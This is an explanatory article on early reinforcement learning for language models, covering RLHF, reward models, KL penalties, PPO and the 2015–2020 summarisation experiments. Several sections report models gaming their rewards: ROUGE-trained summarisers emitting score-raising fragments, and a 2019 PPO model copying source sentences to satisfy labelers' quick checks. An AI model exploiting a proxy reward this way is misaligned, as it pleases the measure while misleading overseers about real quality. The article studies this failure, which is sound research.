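# Reinforcement learning for summaries, stories, instructions and maths problems: what the early experiments on language models found

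## How does reinforcement learning train a language model?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Its best-known early successes were programs that play video games and control simulated robots. A language model is a program that writes text by giving each possible next word a probability. Between about 2015 and 2023, researchers used reinforcement learning to improve language models at summarising, writing stories, following instructions and solving maths problems. The most famous product of that work is ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) quotes the chatbot's announcement, in which OpenAI credits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward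 that stands in for people's preferences.

### What imitation leaves out

The language models that OpenAI trained on human preferences, from 2019 onwards, were first pretrained. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Training lowers the loss, which here is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5.

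A model trained this way continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Lambert notes that a model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, starts from this mismatch.

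The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training with the same loss on examples of good outputs, such as summaries or answers that people have written. SFT takes little compute and helps a great deal, but it still trains the model to imitate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the loss penalises an invented fact and a harmless synonym equally. Suppose a human summary reads "The council rejected the plan", and the model gives "rejected" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that word is 0.69 whether the other half of the probability is on "refused", which would be fine, or on "approved", which would be false.

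Stiennon and colleagues list two further problems. The model has to assign probability to all the human examples, including the bad ones. In training it always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead it to produce text unlike anything in the examples.

Reinforcement learning scores complete outputs that the model itself produced. Low scores give the model information about what to avoid, which a set of good examples does not contain.

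### The loop

In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Lambert explains that the language-model version is much simpler, because each episode has only one prompt, one output and one reward. The language model is the policy, the rule that gives each possible output a probability. Pretraining has already taught it to write, so it starts with an advantage that a game-playing agent doesn't have.

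Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the loop that the later OpenAI experiments follow:

1. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt.
2. Labelers, people paid to compare outputs, pick the one they like best.
3. The researchers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

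The team can then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat the process. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both used SFT first, so that the policy was already a competent imitator when the process began.

A reward model scores the outputs because there are far too many for the labelers to score themselves. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a training run used 2 million outputs, while the labelers supplied between 5,000 and 60,000 comparisons for the main models. The idea of learning a reward from a small number of human judgments came from work outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. The method needed human judgments on under 1% of the agent's behaviour.

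Repeating the cycle matters because the reward model is trained on only certain kinds of output. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike that training data, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. On the summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected labels throughout the run and retrained the reward model 19 times. They found this process hard to debug, and label quality hard to control, because a careless labeller's answers could enter training before anyone noticed. Stiennon and colleagues instead alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining.

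### From comparisons to a number

Labelers compare outputs because they have trouble scoring them on an absolute scale. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons carried almost as much information. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers for the better of two summaries, Ziegler and colleagues for the best of four, and Ouyang and colleagues for a ranking of four to nine outputs, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

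Turning choices into a reward takes an assumption about how choices arise, and all of these papers use a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a labeler prefers output 1 to output 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

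The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number. Training lowers the pairwise loss,

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other).

If the reward model scores the preferred summary 1 point above the other, then σ(1) = 0.73, so the model gives the labeler's choice a 73% chance, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. With equal scores, the chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 1 point below the other, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most on pairs it ranks wrongly, and hardly at all on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

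Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities the formula gives, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers set it by hand. Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0. The formula also implies that a person is almost certain to choose the higher-scoring option if the gap is large enough, but people sometimes make mistakes even then. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of people's choices are random.

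### The KL penalty

A reward model is an estimate, fitted to a limited set of outputs. If the policy is free to do anything that raises the score, it will find outputs that score well for bad reasons (the name for this is overoptimisation). So the experiments charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives output y on prompt x, and ρ(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. The policy trains on the penalised reward

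R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to produce an output, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3β, where β sets the penalty's strength. If the policy is less likely to produce it, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model, which is zero when they agree and grows as they diverge.

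Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task, because labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty was meant to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

For a given reward and a given β, the best possible policy has an exact form:

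π_opt(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The new probabilities come from multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if a prompt has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, with starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, the multipliers at β = 1 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the third row below.

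| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

Why is this the optimum? Work out the penalised reward of each output in the β = 1 row. C earns 2 − log(0.34/0.10), which is 0.77. B earns 1 − log(0.38/0.30), again 0.77, and A earns 0 − log(0.28/0.60), 0.77 once more. When every output pays the same after the charge, shifting probability from one to another gains nothing. (In general, the average penalised reward of any policy equals a constant minus β times its KL divergence from π_opt, so it is highest when the two coincide.)

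The table also shows why a small β allows more drift. The formula divides the reward by β, so a small β magnifies every difference in reward. C starts out one sixth as likely as A, and the reward multiplies C's odds relative to A by 1.2 at β = 10, by 7.4 at β = 1, and by 55 at β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the output with the highest reward, however unlikely it was at the start. Here that output is C, which is excellent if C really is the best output but a problem if the reward model has overrated it.

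An output to which the starting model gives probability zero stays at zero whatever the value of β, since zero times anything is zero. Under this formula, reinforcement learning only reweights what the model could already produce. How much this limits training depends on how much a large model can produce with some tiny probability.

Researchers choose β by trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at a target.

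### PPO

The formula for π_opt defines the policy that training aims for, but nobody can compute it directly for real text, because that would require listing every possible summary. The experiments approach it by trial and error, mostly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

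In each round of PPO, the current policy writes a batch of outputs, and each output receives a reward. A separate network, the value function, estimates the reward still to come from each point in the text. The advantage is the reward received minus this estimate. An ordinary summary of an easy article may score well and still have a negative advantage, because most summaries of that article would have scored better. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, in several small updates on the same batch. The reward model gives one score for the whole summary, as Stiennon and colleagues explain, but PPO treats each token as a separate action, so the value function helps to work out which tokens contributed to the score.

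Repeated updates on one batch are economical but risky: they can carry the policy a long way on the strength of a few lucky samples. PPO's answer is a clip. Let the ratio be a token's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

with ε typically 0.2. Take a token with probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective; raising it further adds nothing, so the incentive to go on disappears. With a negative advantage the same happens at 0.08. The "min" makes the arrangement lopsided on purpose: if an update has moved a good token the wrong way, down to 0.05 say, the clip does not apply and the objective still registers the full damage, so later updates can repair it. On Schulman and colleagues' robot tasks, leaving the clip out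 gave results worse than useless on average.

The clip limits how far the policy can move during a round from where it began that round, but over hundreds of rounds the policy could still drift far from the starting model. The KL penalty discourages this by penalising distance from the starting model throughout training.

Even so, PPO may not reach the optimal policy, π_opt. On a task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate π_opt, the model still fell clearly short of it after training on the usual 2 million outputs, but longer training closed most of the gap.

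### Best-of-n and expert iteration

PPO needs several large networks in memory at once and a lot of tuning. Two simpler methods use the same reward. If they do as well as PPO, then PPO's gains come from the reward rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm.

Best-of-n does not train the policy any further. The model generates n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In the toy case above with n = 4, the user gets C with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, the chance that at least one of the four outputs is C. The user gets B 53% of the time and A only 13%, for an average reward of 1.21, which is higher than the β = 1 policy's. But every answer takes four times as much compute to produce, for as long as anyone uses the model, whereas PPO needs a lot of extra compute only once, during training.

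In expert iteration, the model writes many outputs, the researchers keep the good ones and fine-tune the model on them as in SFT, and the improved model writes the next batch. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a single round of this process. A model writes several revisions of a text in response to written criticism, a scoring function selects the best one, and the selected revisions become the fine-tuning data. Lambert calls this combination of filtering and fine-tuning rejection sampling. If fine-tuning copied the selected outputs perfectly, one round of best-of-4 in the toy case would change the model's probabilities to 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. A second round would change them to roughly 0, 0.19 and 0.81. Because there is no KL penalty, the model drifts further from its starting point with every round, and researchers usually limit the drift by stopping early.

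### Three places a reward can come from

Nothing in PPO, best-of-n or expert iteration requires the reward to come from human preferences. The early experiments drew on three sources.

The oldest kind of reward is an automatic score, a formula that compares the output with a human-written reference or checks it for some feature. It takes very little computation, but it is useful only to the extent that the formula measures quality. Next came the reward model described above, which is learned from people's preferences. It suits tasks where people can recognize a good output but cannot write down a rule for one. It takes labelers' time, and it misses whatever they overlook.

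For maths, a third option is to reward the model if its final answer matches the known one. This is now called a verifiable reward. Lambert dates the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to autumn 2024, and describes the method as a main area of innovation since. The early maths experiments also used models trained to assess correctness. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer, and an answer key is enough to label its training data. A process reward model scores each step of the written reasoning, so somebody normally has to label the steps.

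### What the measures measure

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's output to another's, so 50% means a draw. It depends on the opponent and the judge. Stiennon and colleagues report wins against human-written reference summaries, while Ouyang and colleagues mainly report wins against their largest SFT model, so a 60% win rate in one paper isn't comparable to 60% in the other. Ziegler and colleagues count a win when at least two of three labelers agree. Win rate also doesn't measure the margin of preference, since a slightly better summary and a far better one each count as one win.

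ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. With the earlier reference, "The council rejected the plan", the false summary "The council approved the plan" shares four words out of five and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.8, while the true summary "Councillors voted the proposal down" shares one and gets 0.2. These errors partly average out over thousands of summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues cite a series of studies that found ROUGE a poor match for human judgment.

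Final-answer error, used for maths, is the share of problems on which the model's last line is wrong. It is objective, and blind to the working: a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. Trace error fills that gap. Among the problems answered correctly, it is the share whose written reasoning contains a mistake. (A further measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.)

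### A short timeline

Ziegler and colleagues list most of the work on automatic scores before 2019, and Lambert covers much of what followed.

- 2015: Ranzato and colleagues (ROUGE as a reward)
- 2017: Paulus and colleagues (ROUGE again); Christiano and colleagues (human comparisons); Schulman and colleagues (PPO)
- 2018: Tambwekar and colleagues (stories); Wu and Hu (summaries)
- 2019: Böhm and colleagues; Ziegler and colleagues
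- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues; Zhou and Xu (stories)
- 2021: Wu and colleagues (whole books); Cobbe and colleagues (the GSM8K maths problems)
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT); ChatGPT
- 2023: *Let's Verify Step by Step* (process reward models); direct preference optimisation

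## Did training on automatic scores make better summaries?

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers who trained summarisers on ROUGE got higher ROUGE scores. People who read the summaries saw only a small improvement, and in one experiment they found the summaries much worse. Reinforcement learning could evidently raise a chosen score, so researchers had to work out which score to use.

Most of the models in these experiments were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Researchers trained these models more or less from scratch on pairs of articles and summaries, and the models wrote much weaker English than large pretrained models do.

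### Two faults of word-by-word training

At Facebook, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to repair two faults in supervised training. One is exposure bias, the name for the gap between continuing a person's text in training and continuing the model's own text in use. The other is that the training loss scores single words, while researchers judged the finished text by ROUGE or, in translation, by BLEU. (BLEU measures how many of the output's phrases of up to four words also occur in a reference, and marks down short outputs.)

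Supervised training can't target such a score directly, because a slight change in the model's probabilities usually leaves the output and its score unchanged, which gives the training no gradient to follow. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, avoids this problem. The model samples a whole text, and the algorithm makes every word in it more likely if the text's score is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. The baseline serves the same purpose as PPO's value function.

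REINFORCE did not work on its own, because a model that starts by choosing words at random almost never finds a good text among the 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word texts from a 10,000-word vocabulary. The team's method, MIXER, therefore starts with supervised training and gradually switches to REINFORCE. The summarisation task was to write a newspaper headline from the first sentence of the article, with about 180,000 training examples. The model first made 20 passes through these examples using the ordinary supervised loss. For the next five passes, it wrote the last two words of each headline itself and trained on those with REINFORCE. Then it wrote the last four words, then the last six, and so on until it was writing entire headlines.

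| Task | Score | Supervised | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

Data as Demonstrator is an earlier method that addresses only exposure bias. It sometimes feeds the model its own previous word but still trains it towards the next word of the reference. For example, if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again. In translation, it achieved most of MIXER's gain. On headlines, it did worse than plain supervised training, so MIXER's improvement there seems to have come from rewarding the whole text.

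Ranzato and colleagues also scored the headlines with BLEU, and the results raise doubts about how much of that improvement was real. The supervised model got 8.16, and MIXER trained on ROUGE-2 got only 5.80. MIXER trained on BLEU did well on both measures, with 9.32 on BLEU and 15.1 on ROUGE-2. A likely reason for the difference is that their version of ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output, so padding doesn't lower the score, whereas it does lower BLEU. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about speech. Training on one overlap score gave the best result on that score, but usually made others worse.

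Ranzato and colleagues collected no human ratings, but they did print some examples. In one, the Greek prime minister warns that Greece risks bankruptcy if it does not take radical measures. MIXER's headline begins "greece does not take radical measures", which turns the condition into a fact. (The supervised model's headline for the same sentence was barely readable.)

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports both automatic scores and human ratings. Google's team combined eight English-to-French models and refined them with reinforcement learning on BLEU, which raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, who scored 500 sentences from 0 to 6, gave the translations 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after it. The team noted that the sample was small and that a gain of 0.81 BLEU might be too slight for people to notice. Still, it left reinforcement learning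 out of its experiments on Google's production data.

### Self-critical training on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), at the software company Salesforce, moved from headlines to multi-sentence summaries in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. Their main dataset had about 287,000 training articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The articles averaged 632 tokens and the summaries 53.

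They used a variant of REINFORCE called self-critical policy gradient. For each article, the model writes two summaries. One is a random sample from its probabilities. For the other, which serves as the baseline, the model takes the most likely word at every step. The loss is

loss = (r_greedy − r_sample) × Σ log p(word),

where r is the ROUGE-L score and the sum runs over the words of the sampled summary. Suppose the greedy summary scores 0.40 and the sample 0.45. The bracket is −0.05, so training lowers the loss by making the sample's words more likely. If the sample had scored 0.35, the bracket would be +0.05 and the same words would become less likely. The model is its own yardstick, and there is no need for a separate network to estimate the baseline.

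Paulus and colleagues expected that a model could raise its ROUGE score without writing better summaries, so they also trained a mixed model, whose loss is a weighted sum of the self-critical loss and the ordinary supervised loss. Both reinforcement-trained models started from the best supervised model. Five raters then scored each summary for a set of 100 articles, from 1 to 10, for readability and for relevance (how well it captured the important parts).

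| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reinforcement-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but by far the worst readability. One of its summaries, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while summaries of the same article by the supervised and mixed models scored 41.6 and 44.0.

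The mixed model is the best evidence that training on ROUGE could help. People rated its summaries higher than the supervised model's on both scales, but only by about 0.3 points out of 10, and Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error. Neither scale measured accuracy. The supervised loss served roughly the same purpose as the KL penalty in later experiments, but it did not make the summaries accurate. The mixed model's summary of the same article described Button as a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", though he had failed to start the one race there.

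### Why fragments pay

ROUGE-1, as Paulus and colleagues report it, is twice the number of words that the summary and the reference share, divided by the total number of words in both. Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan for a new bridge. Residents had complained about the cost", which has 15 words.

| Summary | Words | Shared | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council rejected the plan for a new bridge. | 9 | 9 | 0.75 |
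| The council rejected the plan for a new bridge. Residents had. The cost. | 13 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Councillors voted down a proposed bridge after local people objected to its price. | 13 | 2 | 0.14 |

The summary with the broken ending gets the highest score, and the good paraphrase again scores close to zero. ROUGE-L gives the same three scores because the shared words come in the same order as in the reference.

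A policy can't see the reference when it writes, so each word it adds has only some probability p of matching. If the two texts share m words so far and contain N words in total, the score is 2m/N, and adding one more word changes the expected score to (2m + 2p)/(N + 1). That is an improvement whenever p is greater than m/N, which is half the current score. At a ROUGE of 0.40, about where these models were, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has a better than one-in-five chance of appearing in the reference (and, for ROUGE-L, in the right place). Common words and names from the article can easily have that chance, and the score doesn't require them to form a sentence. This would explain the fragments at the end of the reinforcement-only summaries. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped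 abruptly.

### How well does ROUGE agree with people?

ROUGE ranks summarisation systems fairly well when its scores are averaged over many articles, but it is much weaker at scoring individual summaries, which is what reinforcement learning uses it for. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) measured this weakness in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, using systems that write answers to questions. For one system, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human judgment of single answers was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Bad answers reliably got low scores, but so did many good ones. Of the 1,100 distinct answers that raters judged correct, 815 scored below 0.5.

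Chaganty and colleagues also cite a 2008 report on an earlier summarisation contest. Developers had tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but human judges saw hardly any improvement.

Later work also cast doubt on how automatic scores rank systems. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems whose automatic scores were close, as they usually are when a paper claims an improvement. For these pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was near zero.

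### A reward learned from ratings

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, kept the reinforcement learning but replaced the reward. They used ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had collected for summaries of 500 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Each article had four summaries from machines and one written by a person, and five crowd workers rated each of the 2,500 summaries.

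The new reward took the article and the summary as input and needed no reference summary. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, turned both texts into numbers, and a small network on top learned to predict which of two summaries people had rated higher, using the same pairwise loss as later reward models. On articles held out from training, the correlation between its scores and the human ratings was 0.51, against 0.29 for ROUGE-1. Böhm and colleagues also counted a summary as good if it had a high average rating and ranked in the top two for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-1 picked out as good, 39% met this standard, compared with 56% for the learned reward. A policy trained on the learned reward could therefore still be rewarded for many bad summaries.

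This comparison is a little unfair to ROUGE, which mostly measures content. Chaganty and colleagues asked about fluency, repetition and overall quality, and deliberately left the choice of content for later work, so one would expect ROUGE to do poorly against their ratings.

The test of the trained policies avoids that problem, because the new raters were told to consider whether a summary was informative and faithful to the article, as well as concise and grammatical. Böhm and colleagues took an existing system that picks out sentences and then rephrases them, and trained the sentence picker once on ROUGE and once on the learned reward. The version trained on the learned reward had a lower ROUGE-1 score than the ROUGE version (39.2 against 40.9) but a higher average human rating (2.20 against 1.75 on a three-point scale). Three raters compared the two versions on 20 articles, and rated the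 learned-reward version higher on 15 and the ROUGE version higher on three. This was a very small test, though the difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.0057).

They also compared three systems that only copy sentences, this time with five raters and 30 articles. The order by ROUGE-1 was the exact reverse of the order by human rating:

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Human rating (1 to 3) |
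|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| NeuralTD | Learned | 39.6 | 2.52 |

These systems differ in more than their rewards. NeuralTD, for example, trained afresh on every article and got a bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences, which tend to hold the main facts in news stories. The test that changed only the sentence picker's reward is therefore better evidence of how the reward affects summaries. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with a learned reward again in 2020, at a larger scale.

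The rephrasing step had only supervised training, so a better reward for choosing sentences couldn't fix its mistakes. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, had turned up late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

### Overlap scores on modern models

Overlap scores have become less reliable as summaries have become better written. *References Matter* (2025) finds that the scores generally match people's judgements less closely for summaries by large language models than for those by older systems, although the two sets of summaries also cover different texts. One response is to reward several qualities at once. In *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a summariser for consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency, and adjust the reward during training so that no single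 quality dominates.

One surprising result favours overlap scores. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained modern pretrained models to follow instructions with BLEU as the only reward. This raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. Training it with a learned reward model instead gave 45.9, and supervised fine-tuning gave 40.0. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher than both other methods.

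One probable reason this worked when ROUGE had failed in 2017 is that the starting models could already write fluent English, so training was less likely to lead them to produce strings of fragments. The quality of the references also mattered. Chang and colleagues measured how often BLEU gave the higher score to whichever of two chatbot answers people preferred. With five references per question, written by a range of language models, it did so 74% of the time, slightly less often than strong reward models. With a single reference from a very small model, it did so 61% of the time, less often than always choosing the longer answer would (65%).

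## Did training on human preferences make better summaries?

In 2019, OpenAI used human preferences to train a model whose summaries labelers preferred to human-written ones, but the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source. In 2020, OpenAI repeated the work with larger models and better-trained labelers. The largest model copied no more than its SFT counterpart, and people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones. Two groups outside OpenAI later used the same method on open models and also found gains.

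### The first attempt

Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles that earlier researchers had used with ROUGE, and a collection of Reddit posts called TL;DR. The name is short for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users use to label summaries of their own long posts. These summaries serve as the references.

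The main models went straight from pretraining to PPO, without training on the references, and used a reward model fitted to as many as 60,000 labels. The team compared them with GPT-2 before any fine-tuning, an SFT model trained on the references, a model trained with SFT and then PPO, and lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the source. For each pairing, labelers compared summaries of 1,024 texts. The table shows how often they preferred the model trained by PPO alone with 60,000 labels.

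| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| SFT | 97% | 80% |
| SFT, then PPO | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 45% | 40% |

Human evaluators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, a result that Ziegler and colleagues found worrying. It would be surprising if a small 2019 model really wrote better summaries than people that often. The model also lost to lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of a text and involves no learning. Lead-3 itself beat the human-written references by 97% to 3% on Reddit posts and 89% to 11% on news.

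The ranking by ROUGE was different. On news articles, the average of the three ROUGE scores was 28.7 for the PPO model, 31.1 for the SFT model, and 31.6 for both lead-3 and the model trained with SFT and then PPO.

On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of its comparisons with the model trained on 30,000. With 1,024 texts, the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of texts can't explain that result. Ziegler and colleagues attribute it to noise, and note elsewhere that training runs varied considerably. A ten-point difference between two similar models therefore means little here, but the margins over the reference summaries are far too large to dismiss as noise.

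### Smart copiers

The PPO model won because it copied whole sentences from the source text. These made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Some earlier summarisers had components for copying, but GPT-2 had none, so it learned to copy entirely from training.

One post in the paper's samples is by a musician who admires the singer Emma Blackery. The model skipped the opening paragraph, which explains why the post is on Reddit, and reproduced the next few sentences almost word for word. The poster's own summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could reasonably prefer the copied sentences to the poster's summary.

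The skipped opening is typical, and it is why the team called these models "smart copiers". On Reddit, the PPO model began its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time. That fell to 0.2% for posts that began with a greeting or filler word, such as "hi" or "okay". But GPT-2 without fine-tuning never copied those openings, so the model may not have learned to skip them from the labelers.

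One advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted how many made only statements that the source supported.

| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then PPO | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| PPO only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The SFT models paraphrased, but they often swapped names or merged several sentences in a way that changed the meaning. The model trained with SFT and then PPO copied 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, far less than the PPO-only model, and was about as accurate as SFT alone. With models this weak, readers who wanted the facts were better off with copied sentences.

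### Why did the labelers reward copying?

Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for the copying, and both may be true. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers to mark down summaries that included information not in the text, but had not told them to mark down copying. GPT-2 already copied sometimes before PPO, and was accurate when it did, so training made copying more common.

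The accuracy counts allow a rough test of this explanation. Suppose labelers cared only about accuracy, always spotted errors, and chose at random when both summaries were accurate or both were wrong. On Reddit, the PPO model was accurate 87% of the time and the SFT model 27%. If errors in one were unrelated to errors in the other, the PPO model would be the only accurate one in 64% of comparisons, and the two would tie in 33%. The PPO model would then win 64% plus half of 33%, or about 80%. The same calculation for news gives 67%. Its actual win rates were 97% on Reddit and 80% on news, so labelers were also responding to something else. That could have been a legitimate quality, such as how much of the text a summary covered.

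The other explanation is that labelers mainly checked for copying because it let them work quickly. It takes only a moment to see whether a summary's sentences appear in the source. Ziegler and colleagues thought this was needed to explain why labelers so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. In their view, the labelers' idea of quality differed from the one the researchers wanted the model to learn.

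The agreement figures support them. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, where random choices would agree 25% of the time, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the labelers 46% of the time, according to the main text. (In an appendix the figure is 38%, and 46% is the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, so the main text may have picked up the wrong number.)

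The quality checks did not catch the problem. The labelling company, Scale AI, mixed in test questions on which trusted workers had already agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But the test questions used outputs of the original GPT-2. As PPO changed the model, its outputs looked less and less like these, so workers could in principle tell which questions were tests. The final evaluation couldn't reveal the problem either, because it used the same pool of labellers as the training data. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such an evaluation can show only that the model has learned to satisfy those labellers.

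### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tried to improve the labels. They collected the comparisons in batches, which gave them time to check the work, and dealt with the labelers directly. New labelers went through paid training on comparisons that the researchers had also judged. For some comparisons, the labelers were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked quickly enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Those labelers could then ask questions in a shared chat room, and they sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The team dismissed the weakest performers.

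The researchers also changed the task. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can read only the summary. Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This step was intended to expose ambiguities, but it also made labelers read each summary for its meaning before they could compare it with the post.

Labelers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These choices were between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%, and the numbers are not directly comparable with the 2019 ones. One way to put them on a common scale is

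(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement.

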